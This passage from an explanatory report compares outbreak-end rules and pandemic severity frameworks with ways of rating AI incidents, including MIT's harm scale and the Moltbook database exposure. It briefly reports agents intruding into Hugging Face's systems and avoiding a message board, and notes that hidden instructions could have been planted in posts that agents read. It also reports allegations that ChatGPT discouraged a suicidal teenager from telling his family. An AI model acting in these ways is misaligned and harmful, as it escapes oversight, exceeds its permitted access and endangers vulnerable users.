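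Small clusters also make it harder to tell whether control measures worked. Keita and colleagues credit vaccination and the supervised housing for stopping the Beni cluster at eight cases, but they acknowledge that such clusters of Ebola often die out by chance. The end of one cluster therefore doesn't show that the same measures will stop the next.

### A probability instead of a fixed wait

Officials can estimate the probability of any further case and declare the outbreak over when it falls below a limit they have chosen, instead of waiting a fixed number of days. Nishiura and colleagues did this for an outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, in South Korea. Doctors diagnosed the last patient on July 4, 2015. The longest incubation period for MERS is 14 days, so under WHO's rule the government could have declared the outbreak over on August 2. Nishiura and colleagues estimated that the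 probability of further cases fell below 5% on July 21 and reached 1% on July 23. They assumed that doctors had missed no cases, which was reasonable because health workers had traced all the contacts of people infected late in the outbreak.

The calculation depends on the serial interval, which is the time from one patient's first symptoms to the first symptoms of someone that patient infected. As the quiet continues, fewer of the cases that known patients could have caused are still to appear. Ogi-Gittins, Polonsky and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak*, give this formula for an outbreak in which every patient is known:

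probability of further cases = 1 − e^(−R × γ)

γ is the sum, over all patients, of the portion of each patient's expected onward cases that would not yet have appeared.

For Ebola, the serial interval averages 15.3 days, with a standard deviation of 9.3. If it follows a gamma distribution, about 1.5% of onward cases appear more than 42 days after the first patient's symptoms. Suppose there is one recent patient and R would be 1.5 without control measures. Forty-two days after that patient fell ill, the probability of further cases is 1 − e^(−1.5 × 0.015), or about 2%. If an undetected second person fell ill three weeks after the known patient, about 23% of that person's onward cases are still to come at that same point, which raises the probability to about 30%.

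Ogi-Gittins and colleagues applied a fuller version to a 2018 outbreak of 54 cases in Équateur, in western Congo. For the start of each week, they calculated whether the emergency team could have left with less than a 5% chance of further cases, assuming that R would return to its earlier level of about 2.8.

| Share of cases reported | Earliest safe departure |
|---|---|
| 100% | July 23 |
| 80% | August 6 |
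| 50% | August 27 |

The team left on July 24, which met the 5% limit only if responders had found nearly every case.

Researchers disagree widely about whether 42 days is enough. Hart and colleagues estimated that when Congo declared two other outbreaks over, in 2017 and 2020, the risk of further cases was 0.12% and 0.01%, respectively. *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak* (Djaafara, Imai and colleagues, 2020) simulated Ebola outbreaks and found that in most scenarios, confidence that the outbreak was over was less than 46% after 42 days.

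Part of the gap comes from missed cases. Djaafara and colleagues include them, but Hart and colleagues leave them out, so their estimates are too optimistic for a country that misses many cases. Much of the rest seems to come from how Djaafara and colleagues ran their simulation. They ran each outbreak forward from the last known patient's recovery or death and counted every run with a case after day 42. By their description, this includes runs in which other cases would have appeared during the 42 days. A country that has searched well for that long and found nothing can rule out most of those runs, so 46% is too pessimistic for it.

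Djaafara and colleagues propose a smaller change than their 46% suggests. They would count from the last patient's first symptoms, because that date does not depend on delays in testing or burial, and make a preliminary declaration after 63 days. Ebola patients in West Africa recovered about 15 days after their first symptoms or died after about 8, so the preliminary declaration would come roughly 6 days later than a declaration does now if the last patient recovered, and 13 days later if the patient died. A final declaration would follow after 90 more days of heightened surveillance, a period that WHO already recommends.

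### Survivors who still carry the virus

None of these waiting times allows for survivors in whom the virus persists. Laboratories sequenced the virus from the April 2020 cluster and found that the closest match came from a patient who had fallen ill in July 2019, not from Beni's most recent cases in February. WHO took this as a sign that the source was probably a survivor. Keita and colleagues considered a hidden chain of infections the least likely explanation, because it would have to have gone unnoticed for more than six months. Nobody has established how the taxi driver caught the virus.

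Doctors had already traced a relapse in the same outbreak. Mbala-Kingebeni, Pratt and colleagues (2021), in *Ebola Virus Transmission Initiated by Systemic Ebola Virus Disease Relapse*, describe a motorcycle taxi driver who left treatment in June 2019 after two negative tests. He fell ill again 149 days later and infected 29 people before he died. Those infections led to 62 more cases. Virus samples from his two illnesses differed by only two mutations, which pointed to a relapse rather than a new infection. If he had been the last patient of an outbreak, the 42-day wait and the 90 days of extra surveillance after it would have ended 17 days before his relapse.

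The West African epidemic of 2013 to 2016 had similar flare-ups. WHO's *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia; West Africa is at zero* (2016) reports that Liberia was first declared free of Ebola transmission in May 2015 and that the virus then returned twice. Djaafara and colleagues cite flare-ups 51 to 80 days after such declarations as evidence that 42 days is too short. But Keita and colleagues attribute at least eight of the region's flare-ups to survivors, and the simulations do not include infection from survivors.

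Waiting longer before declaring an outbreak over is not a practical answer, because researchers have found Ebola virus in semen up to 500 days after recovery. *Public health round-up* records the death of a woman from Ebola in Beni in August 2022, whose virus was genetically linked to the outbreak that had officially ended 26 months earlier.

Separately from the countdown, Congo's authorities offered monthly check-ups and tests of body fluids to the more than 1,100 people who had recovered, and WHO reported that over 90% attended each month. When WHO announced the end of the outbreak, it warned that new cases could still arise from survivors or from animals.

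After an AI incident, however long responders wait, they also cannot rule out that someone will later use a stolen password, but the owner can remove the danger by changing the password.

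## The US framework for rating a pandemic's severity

Officials have to turn an estimate of how deadly a new disease is into decisions, such as whether to close schools. In 2007 CDC published the Pandemic Severity Index for this purpose, with five categories like those for hurricanes. The category depended on the case fatality ratio alone, and CDC assumed that 30% of the population would fall ill. Holloway, Rasmussen and colleagues explain in *Updated Preparedness and Response Framework for Influenza Pandemics* that the index overestimated severity in 2009 because early reports overrepresent severe cases.

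In 2013, Reed and colleagues at CDC proposed a replacement, the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework, which CDC adopted the next year. They objected to relying on a single fatality ratio partly because deaths come weeks after the first symptoms, and partly because an average hides the groups at highest risk. The ratio also leaves out how many people catch the disease. In the 2010 US population of about 309 million, a virus that kills 0.1% of those who fall ill would kill about 31,000 people if 10% of the population fell ill, and about 93,000 if 30% did. Even a virus that kills very few people can fill hospitals and keep many workers at home.

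### A coarse rating first

Officials using the framework rate transmissibility (how easily the virus spreads) separately from clinical severity (how ill it makes people). While data are poor, they only decide whether each is on the low or the high side. These are some of the published cut-offs:

| Indicator | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
|---|---|---|
| Household members who catch it from the first patient | Under 20% | Over 20% |
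| People in a community or workplace who fall ill | Under 20% | Over 20% |
| Reproduction number | 1.0 to 1.7 | Over 1.8 |
| Case fatality ratio, upper boundary | Under 1% | Over 1% |
| Share of cases admitted to hospital, upper boundary | Under 10% | Over 10% |
| Deaths as a share of hospital admissions | Under 10% | Over 10% |

If severity is high, officials may offer early treatment to everyone who is ill and try to slow the spread. If only transmissibility is high, they may still try to slow the spread, but they also prepare for absences at schools and workplaces.

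The words "upper boundary" make the rating more cautious. By May 1, 2009, CDC knew of 141 confirmed influenza cases in the United States and one death. The crude ratio of deaths to cases was 0.7%, under the cut-off, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 3.9%. An official using this table would have rated the severity as high. According to *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (Qualls, Levitt and colleagues, 2017), CDC reacted strongly that day, advising communities with confirmed cases to consider closing schools. On May 5, with 403 cases and few people in hospital, it said schools did not need to close.

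CDC was right to change its advice, but some health departments had trouble explaining the change to communities that had closed their schools or were about to. A strict reading of the table would have kept the rating high for longer than CDC did. With one death, the upper boundary falls below 1% only after about 555 cases.

The 1% cut-off also allows for missed cases. Reed and colleagues set it ten times higher than the midpoint of the finer scale because the first American fatality ratio in 2009 had been about ten times too high. But the cut-off for deaths among hospital patients is about the same at both stages. Missing mild cases hardly affects that ratio, since most of them never reach a hospital.

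The allowance is a weakness if the next disease differs from the 2009 virus. Suppose doctors find every case of a disease that kills 2% of patients, and cases double every five days. The crude ratio would be about 0.27%, as in the earlier COVID-19 calculations. With enough cases for a narrow confidence interval, an official would rate the severity as low to moderate, although a true ratio of 2% gets the top score on the finer scale. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly account for the delay before deaths. They reasonably argue that missed cases matter more for influenza, but people later used the framework for a coronavirus.

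### The finer scale and the score for 2009

When better data arrive, officials score transmissibility from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 7.

| Score | Community members who fall ill, % | Household members who fall ill, % | Reproduction number | Clinic visits for influenza-like illness at the peak, % | Case fatality ratio, % | Cases admitted to hospital, % | Deaths per 100 hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
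| 1 | <10 | <5 | <1.1 | 1–3 | <0.02 | <0.5 | <3 |
| 2 | 11–15 | 6–10 | 1.2–1.3 | 4–6 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.5–0.8 | 4–6 |
| 3 | 16–20 | 11–15 | 1.4–1.5 | 7–9 | 0.05–0.1 | 0.8–1.5 | 7–9 |
| 4 | 21–24 | 16–20 | 1.6–1.7 | 10–12 | 0.1–0.25 | 1.5–3 | 10–12 |
| 5 | >25 | >21 | >1.8 | >13 | 0.25–0.5 | 3–5 | 13–15 |
| 6 | | | | | 0.5–1 | 5–7 | 16–18 |
| 7 | | | | | >1 | >7 | >18 |

The overall score on each axis is the median of the indicators available. For the 2009 pandemic, Reed and colleagues published these values:

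| Indicator | Value in 2009 | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| Household members who fell ill | 13% | 3 |
| Community members who fell ill | 20% | 3 |
| Clinic visits at the peak | 7% | 3 |
| Reproduction number | 1.4 | 3 |
| **Transmissibility** | | **3** |
| Case fatality ratio | 0.02% | 2 |
| Cases admitted to hospital | 0.05% | 2 |
| Deaths per 100 hospital admissions | 4.7 | 2 |
| **Clinical severity** | | **2** |

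The hospital figure of 0.05% is almost certainly a misprint. Under the published cut-offs, it should score 1, not 2. It also conflicts with the other two severity figures. The share of cases that die should roughly equal the share admitted to hospital multiplied by the share of hospital patients who die, but 0.05% times 4.7% is 0.002%, about a ninth of the published fatality ratio. If the true figure is 0.5%, the product is 0.024%, which rounds to the published 0.02%, and the score of 2 is correct. Reed and colleagues also give a range of 0.16 to 1.44% in the technical appendix, which includes 0.5% but not 0.05%.

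The misprint does not affect the result, because even if the hospital indicator scored 1, the median of 2, 1 and 2 would still be 2. The fatality ratio is also consistent with CDC's estimate of about 12,000 deaths in the pandemic's first year. If 20% of 309 million people fell ill and 0.02% of them died, the total would be 12,360.

The column of 3s and 2s makes the evidence look more consistent than it was. Estimates of the reproduction number in the appendix range from 1.0 to 3.3, enough to cover every score from 1 to 5. The household indicator scored 3 when researchers counted everyone with symptoms, but only 1 when they required a laboratory test. The published table leaves out the second result, though the median would have been 3 with either score.

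Separate scores for each age group are more informative than the overall score. Of people under 18, 26% fell ill and 0.005% of those died, for scores of 5 and 1. Of people over 65, 15% fell ill and 0.18% of those died, for scores of 2 and 4. The 0.18% fatality ratio looks too high. With about 40 million Americans in the age group, it implies nearly 11,000 deaths, which would leave about 1,000 among everyone younger. But Qualls and colleagues describe severe outcomes as more common among children and young adults than among the old.

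Reed and colleagues also scored earlier pandemics so that officials could compare a new one with them. The 1918 pandemic scored 5 for transmissibility and 7 for severity, the 1957 pandemic scored 4 and 4, and the 1968 pandemic scored 4 and 3. All three severity scores are based only on the fatality ratio, because no other indicator was available. The ratio for 1968 was 0.05%, which is on the boundary between severity scores of 2 and 3.

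### COVID-19 at 5 and "4 to 7"

*Assessing the severity of COVID-19* (Freitas, Napimoga and Donalisio, 2020) applied the finer scale to the new disease early in the pandemic, mostly with Chinese data. About 22% of household contacts caught the virus and the reproduction number was between 2.0 and 2.5, so every indicator of transmissibility gave a 5. Severity was harder to score, with results ranging from 4 to 7.

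| Group | Deaths / cases | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 1 to 10 | 102 / 653 | 15.6% | 7 |
| China, January 21 to 31 | 494 / 26,468 | 1.9% | 7 |
| China, from February 1 | 102 / 12,030 | 0.8% | 6 |
| Chinese health workers, January 21 to 31 | 2 / 1,036 | 0.2% | 4 |
| South Korea, to March 3 | 28 / 4,812 | 0.6% | 6 |
| United States, to March 3 | 6 / 60 | 10.0% | 7 |
| One Wuhan hospital, patients with known outcomes | 6 / 53 | 11.3% | 4 |

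(The hospital's score comes from the scale for deaths among hospital patients.)

Only two results gave scores at the low end of the range, and both were weak evidence. One came from health workers, who were of working age, and it included only two deaths, too few for a precise ratio. The other came from the Wuhan hospital, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 2.8% to 19.9%, which covers every score from 1 to 7. About two-thirds of the published severity scores were 7s, so taking the median, as Reed and colleagues did, would have given a 7.

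If a quarter of Americans fell ill, a fatality ratio at the bottom of level 4 would mean about 77,000 deaths, and one at the bottom of level 7 would mean about 770,000. That range was too wide for planners to decide how many hospital beds to prepare, but they could still use it to decide whether to act. A score of 4 matched the 1957 pandemic, and CDC's 2007 plans had treated a pandemic like that one as severe, so every score in the range justified strong early measures.

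The high score was about right, since most later estimates of the infection fatality ratio were between 0.5% and 0.8%, and the ratio among people with symptoms was higher. But the method could not have distinguished COVID-19 from a milder disease, because Freitas and colleagues applied a scale meant for better data to raw counts of confirmed cases. The early Mexican figure of 3.5% for the 2009 virus would also have scored 7 on that scale, five levels above the virus's eventual score. The coarse table was the right one for such data because it would have placed COVID-19 on the high side of both axes without the false precision of a seven-point scale.

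### When several weak indicators help

Using several indicators reduces the damage from a bad one, as the misprint in the 2009 table illustrates. Suppose each of three indicators has a 30% chance of falling on the wrong side of a cut-off, and their errors are independent. The median is wrong only if at least two indicators are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%. With five indicators, the probability that the median is wrong falls to about 16%.

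If all the indicators share the same error, the chance stays at 30% no matter how many there are. The framework's three severity ratios use only three counts (cases, hospital admissions and deaths), so an error in any one count affects two of the ratios.

| Problem | Case fatality ratio | Cases admitted to hospital | Deaths among hospital patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories miss mild cases | Too high | Too high | Little change |
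| Many deaths are still to come | Too low | Little change | Too low |
| Hospitals admit mild cases | Little change | Too high | Too low |

Suppose that in 2009 laboratories had found only one in eight cases but every hospital patient and every death. The fatality ratio would have appeared as 0.16% (a score of 4) and the hospital share as 4% (a score of 5). The death rate among hospital patients would still have been accurate, with a score of 2. The median would have been 4, the same as for 1957, because two of the three scores were too high. An official should therefore look at why the indicators disagree before taking the median. If the problem is instead that hospitals admit mild cases, the hospital share will be too high and the death rate among hospital patients too low, so the median may still be right.

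The coarse stage includes some evidence that does not depend on counting patients, such as genetic markers in the virus and experiments on ferrets. Laboratories can produce this evidence soon after they isolate a virus, but Reed and colleagues warn that ferrets may not respond as people do and that the link between the markers and human illness is poorly understood. These indicators are useful mainly because their errors are unlikely to be the same as those in the case counts.

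Responders to an AI incident face the same problem when several of their figures come from one search. METR's counts of agents and messages in the OpenAI intrusion both left out any agent that avoided the message board, so comparing them could not reveal the gap. Hugging Face's log was a better check because it did not depend on that search.

### WHO's version, with confidence stated separately

WHO developed its own system after the 2009 pandemic, at the request of its member states, and launched it in March 2017. The Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment (PISA) originally had three indicators: transmissibility, seriousness of disease, and impact on society and health care. ECDC notes that WHO's June 2024 update split impact into two indicators, one for illness and deaths and another for the strain on health care. PAHO's *PISA*, a seminar report from WHO's regional office for the Americas,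 links the changes to the experience of COVID-19.

Reed and colleagues used fixed cut-offs drawn from American history, whereas countries using PISA set thresholds from their own past seasons. *Implementing the World Health Organization Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment framework* (Pung and Lee, 2019) describes how Singapore set its thresholds. Health officials collected weekly data from hospitals, clinics and the national laboratory. For transmissibility and seriousness, they set alert levels at the 70th and 90th percentiles of the previous two years. They ranked each week's figures against those years and averaged the ranks for each indicator.

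Singapore then rated each indicator as low, moderate or high and recorded a confidence level beside it. This separates how severe the disease seems from how good the evidence is, which "4 to 7" combines. WHO does the same in a different tool, its global risk assessment for COVID-19. Using information up to the end of 2024, WHO rated the risk as high and its confidence in the information as moderate. A high rating with low confidence should prompt officials to take precautions and collect more data, while a high rating with high confidence gives them less reason to wait. For an AI incident, an on-call engineer could enter both the rating and the confidence level in seconds.

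Singapore's alerts for strain on health care were often false. Pung and Lee report sensitivity and specificity above 80%, but only 15 to 30% of the alerts were correct. This happens when the event is rare. If 50 weeks in 1,000 are truly bad, a system with 80% sensitivity and specificity catches 40 of them and raises 190 false alarms in the other 950 weeks, so only 17% of its alerts are correct.

WHO wants countries to use PISA in every influenza season because staff have little time to learn a new tool during a pandemic, according to its *Frequently asked questions on PISA*. Seasonal use also supplies the past data needed to set thresholds. In *Establishing thresholds and parameters for pandemic influenza severity assessment, Australia*, Vette, Bareja and colleagues (2018) set Australia's thresholds using data from 2012 to 2016, then tested them on the 2017 season. The method is harder to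 apply to a new disease, which has no past seasons. Ireland nevertheless adapted it for COVID-19 because the country had no national system for rating a pandemic's severity, according to *Establishing a COVID‐19 pandemic severity assessment surveillance system in Ireland*.

### Criticism and current use

Napoli (2015) criticised the use of "mild", "moderate" and "severe" to rate the 2009 pandemic because three levels were not specific enough to guide action. PISA still uses broad levels, but it applies them to each indicator separately, so a country can report that a virus spreads easily but causes little serious illness. The American framework offers finer scores, though the COVID-19 example suggests that early data rarely justify them. Reed and colleagues warned that officials might have to readjust the scales if people changed their habits in seeing a doctor or laboratories changed their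 testing practices.

CDC's guidance still includes the framework as one of two tools for assessing influenza. The other, the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool, is for viruses that do not yet spread easily among people. Experts use it to score ten features of the virus, the population and the setting. Once a virus is spreading steadily from person to person, officials switch to the severity framework, and the result helps CDC decide which measures to recommend. The framework does not prescribe a response for each score, and state and local officials make the final decision on measures such as closing schools.

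CDC's *Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework (PSAF)* describes the 2009 pandemic as having "moderate transmissibility and clinical severity". Its transmissibility score of 3 out of 5 is moderate, but its clinical severity score of 2 out of 7 is the second-lowest possible. The committee that reviewed WHO's response to the pandemic had criticised WHO for using the word "moderate" without defining it.

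## The MIT scale for rating harm in AI incidents

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have published a scale for AI incidents that, like CDC's pandemic framework, sets cut-offs for deaths and other measurable harm. They use it in the AI Incident Tracker, which rates past incidents so that policymakers and researchers can follow trends. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents. All come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports and other published accounts. Each incident is rated from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in each of 13 categories of harm.

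### From types of harm to levels of harm

Ten of the categories come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, where Hoffmann and Frase (2023) set out a taxonomy in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*. A third party can observe and verify tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss. The people who labelled incidents for CSET disagreed more often about intangible harm, such as discrimination or a violation of privacy, which a third party usually cannot observe and verify.

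The taxonomy also separates actual harm from potential harm. If a self-driving car runs a red light and injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, the failure is still a "harm issue" because it could plausibly hurt someone later. When Hoffmann and Frase applied the taxonomy to the AI Incident Database, they dropped this distinction for intangible harms because the distinction was less clear and the reports often lacked the necessary detail.

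They left severity to future work. Mylius (2025), who built the tracker's classification tool, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* a scale that adds measurable criteria to the ten categories. MIT FutureTech, a research group, gave the criteria to experts who were forecasting harm from AI. These are the criteria for five categories:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Infrastructure | Differential treatment |
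|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None to brief local disruption | None to noticeable bias |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people | Moderate to significant local disruption | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people | Regional disruption to failure of a critical service | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
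| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people | Regional to national collapse | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy | Continental to global collapse | Systemic oppression worldwide |

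*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives examples for the same scale. For instance, a brief outage of traffic control counts as level 1 damage to infrastructure.

The levels are broad. One death gets the same level as 99 deaths, and levels 2 to 4 for financial loss each cover a hundredfold range. A loss of $50 billion falls in a gap between levels 4 and 5. In the last column, two careful raters could easily disagree about whether discrimination is "systemic" (level 2) or "institutionalised" (level 3).

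Mylius does not claim that a level in one category is as bad as the same level in another. Yet the tracker's website lets users sort incidents by their highest rating in any category, which makes sense only if the levels are comparable. This sorting ranks a data breach affecting two million people alongside an accident that killed 200.

The current version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* adds three categories to the ten from CSET: psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's grasp of what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The published table of criteria covers only the original ten, and older pages of the tracker and one current page describe only those. An older version also scored direct and indirect harm separately. No version captures harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses.

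### How a language model assigns the levels

People can no longer keep up with the number of reports, so a language model assigns the ratings. In the version Mylius described, the model reads all the reports on an incident, writes a summary and lists the harms by category. In a separate request, the model then rates the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. It also writes a short justification for each decision, which helps people trace mistakes.

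Mylius's spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating was one or two levels away from a human's for about 20% of incidents. The two differed more often in categories that depend on wording than in those with numbers. For financial loss, even a one-level error could mean confusing $500,000 with $50 million.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more formal check. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each rated ten incidents in ten categories, using the same instructions as the model. Their agreement on severity was 0.31 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 0.31 is conventionally considered "fair".

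A score this low is possible even if the reviewers gave the same rating most of the time. For example, suppose two raters each give 90 ratings of level 1 and 10 of level 3, and match on 88 of the 100 cases. Chance alone would produce 82 matches, so kappa is (88 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.33. The raters nearly always agree when a harm is negligible (level 1), but they agree on only 4 of the 16 cases where at least one of them saw substantial harm (level 3).

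The MIT reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on joint ratings, which the researchers used to test eight language models. Several models agreed with the joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. That is a weak standard, and the comparison favours the models because the discussion had probably removed some of each reviewer's mistakes. When run three times on one incident, the models gave the same answer between 69% of the time (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 94% of the time (Claude Opus 4.6), averaged across the study's five classification tasks.

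The reviewers had to ignore anything they knew from outside the reports, so the study tested whether a model reads reports as an expert would. It did not test whether the reports had captured the harm, which is the larger uncertainty while an incident is still unfolding.

### The Moltbook exposure

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and chat. On January 31, 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz told Moltbook's operator that anyone on the internet could read and change its database. While browsing the site as ordinary visitors, they had found a key to the database in the website's code. Such a key is normally harmless, but Moltbook had not set the rules that limit what a visitor can do with it. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database exposed 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, each of which would have let a stranger take over an agent's account.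 The database also held private messages, some containing keys to outside services such as OpenAI's.

This may not count as an AI harm. Hoffmann and Frase count only harm that would not have occurred without the AI system's behaviour. Moltbook's founder said AI had written all of the site's code, but a human programmer could also have forgotten the database settings.

Moltbook closed the last hole less than three hours after Wiz reported the problem, but the known extent of the problem kept growing during that time. Wiz discovered at 00:31 UTC that strangers could edit any post, and at 00:50 it found another table with 29,631 email addresses. Wiz mentions no theft or misuse by anyone else, but another researcher had found the same hole independently, so a thief could have found it too.

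Applying the MIT criteria to Wiz's account gives these levels:

| Category | Harm known to have happened | Harm an attacker could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Financial loss | 1 | 3 |
| Privacy | 3 (or 1, if the rater considers it a contained breach of basic data) | 4 |
| Malicious content | 1 | 2 |

The potential levels rest on guesses about what an attacker would have done. The agents run on OpenClaw, software that lets them take actions and connect to outside services (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Wiz warned that an attacker could have hidden instructions for the agents in edited posts. About 17,000 people owned the agents. If an attack had cost each owner $60, the total would have been $1.02 million, just inside level 3. If it had also exposed the personal data of 60 contacts per owner, it would have affected more than a million people, which is level 4 for privacy. Nobody knows how many agents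 had access to such data.

For financial loss, the known and potential levels are two apart, a difference of at least a hundredfold in money. For privacy, the gap is one level or three, depending on whether the rater counts leaving data exposed as a harm or only as an opportunity for one. Hoffmann and Frase found this distinction too unclear to apply to intangible harm.

Raters could also miscount the victims. Each owner had an average of 88 agents, but a rater who assumed the 1.5 million tokens belonged to 1.5 million people would put the realised privacy harm at 4.

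### Rating an incident that is still running

MIT made its scale for incidents that journalists have already written about, and a responder who uses it earlier will tend to rate too low. The levels for deaths and money depend on totals, so new reports can raise a level but can lower it only by showing that an earlier report was wrong. An early rating is therefore best read as a minimum. The fatality ratio measured in the 2009 pandemic, by contrast, fell as researchers found more mild cases, because those added to the number of known cases but not to the number of deaths.

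In the current tracker, a rating of 1 ("negligible") also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a reader cannot tell whether somebody looked for harm and found none or nobody looked. CSET's first classification of incidents, preserved on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, handled this better by including an "unclear/unknown" severity level, which annotators chose for 16 of 100 incidents. For 44 incidents, they could not say whether harm had occurred or nearly occurred. That edition also counted near misses towards severity, so an accident that almost killed several people could rate as high as one that did.

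*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses an export of the tracker's data with ratings from 0 to 5, and treats 0 as no recorded harm. The export rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately, but does not define any of them as harm that could still happen.

Press coverage determines what the model can rate. The AI Incident Database's entry for Moltbook, *Incident 1364*, relies on a single Business Insider article. The entry's summary gives the number of tokens and email addresses but omits the 17,000 owners and the OpenAI keys, both of which matter to the ratings above. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database records public allegations of harm or near harm without ruling on every factual claim. Hoffmann and Frase found in March 2023 that more than 99% of the database's reports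 were in English. Such biases also distort trends, as the next section discusses.

On July 12, 2026, OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, but no public report existed, so the tracker would have had nothing to rate. Responders can still use the cut-offs if they rate realised and potential harm separately and write "unknown" for anything nobody has checked.

### Ranking harms without numbers

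Responders may know that one harm is worse than another without being able to quantify either. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) designed *AI Harmonics* for this situation. They argue that annotators may agree that a financial loss is worse than an inconvenience and less bad than bodily harm, but are unlikely to agree on the size of those differences.

The method starts with a ranking of M groups of people, from the least to the most severely harmed. For each category of harm, let f(j) be the share of incidents that affected the group with rank j. Vei and colleagues plot a curve that moves right by f(j) and up by 1/M for each group in turn. The score is the area under the curve. If straight lines join the points, it works out as

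score = sum over all groups j of f(j) × (2j − 1) / (2M)

With three groups, a category with 60% of its incidents in the lowest group, 30% in the middle and 10% in the highest scores 0.33. A category with the shares reversed scores 0.67. The second category is worse whatever numbers are assigned to the three groups, as long as the numbers keep the groups in the same order.

Other comparisons are less reliable. A category that affects only the middle group scores 0.5, as does one split equally between the lowest and highest groups. If the highest group suffers deaths and the other two only inconvenience, the split category is far worse, but it gets the same score. The formula spaces the ranks equally, so it still uses numbers even though raters do not have to supply them.

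Vei and colleagues applied the method to 816 annotations from AIAAIC, another collection of AI incidents, and found that political and physical harms scored highest. The order of the categories stayed stable when they changed the severity ranking or added errors to the annotations. But the method compares categories across many incidents, so it cannot rate one live incident. It also assigns severity by the group affected, so mild and grave harm to the same group count equally.

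Responders can borrow the idea of comparing a new incident with past ones. They can decide in minutes that a leak is worse than Moltbook but not as bad as the Hugging Face intrusion, without estimating the cost. The MIT cut-offs are better for deciding when to call in senior staff, because someone else can check whether a loss has passed $1 million.

### Rating the response instead of the damage

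Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, stopped assigning severity levels to its own incidents and described the change in *Against Incident Severities and in Favor of Incident Types*. Its responders now choose a word that describes the situation. The default is "ambiguous", and the alternatives are "isolated", "major", "internal", "security" and "time bomb". A time bomb has not affected customers yet, but many people must act to stop it getting worse. Choosing a word automatically brings in the right people. For example, "security" opens a private channel and invites the security team.

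Honeycomb objects to severity levels because people distort them to get the response they want. An engineer who expects an easy repair may understate a widespread fault to keep other departments out of it, while someone who sees a threat coming may overstate the damage to get help. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *What does the term severity mean*, based on studies of how companies respond to incidents, adds that even experienced engineers' sense of severity can change wildly as an incident unfolds. Responders often know what help they need well before they know how much damage there is.

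Moltbook illustrates the advantage. When Wiz reported the exposure, the known financial loss was level 1, but the label "time bomb" would have conveyed the urgency. Staff can still choose the wrong label. At Honeycomb, "internal" covers tests and does not automatically bring in leadership. OpenAI's staff might well have chosen it for the June 27 port sweep, since the sweep came from a test.

Rating damage is useful because the work left for responders can be a poor guide to what victims have suffered. If a thief has copied a database and gone, responders may have little left to do even if the harm is grave. The response needed also depends on who is responding, because a fault that occupies everyone at a small company may take one engineer at a large one. Regulators and researchers who compare incidents across companies therefore need ratings of harm. Honeycomb's labels would not help them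 much, because most of its incidents ended up as "ambiguous" and its software did not let staff change an incident's type once it had started.

In the first hours, a label for the response is a better basis than the harm levels for deciding whom to call, as long as staff can change the label. The harm levels become more useful once someone has searched the logs for misuse and counted the people affected.

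## Chatbots and self-harm, 2024 to 2025, and separating danger from growing use

Some AI harm is a standing condition, meaning that it continues across many people with no clear start or end, so there is no initial period in which to respond. Since 2024, families have accused chatbots of encouraging people who later died by suicide, or of failing to direct them to help. The deaths followed private conversations, often months apart, and no alert connected them. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that escalation rules must make clear how such patterns count.

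Adam Raine, 16, died in April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. According to the AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT users experiencing suicidal ideation*, transcripts reportedly show the chatbot responding with empathy but at times discouraging him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI, as have many others. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated lawsuits in California. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states sued the company on a single day in October 2026. The complaints contain allegations, and a death after a chatbot conversation does not prove that the chatbot contributed to it.

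ChatGPT grew from about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. With six times as many users, more of them would die by suicide even if the chatbot's replies had no effect on anyone. Anyone judging severity in late 2025 therefore had to work out whether chatbots were becoming more dangerous or only more widely used.

### What OpenAI disclosed

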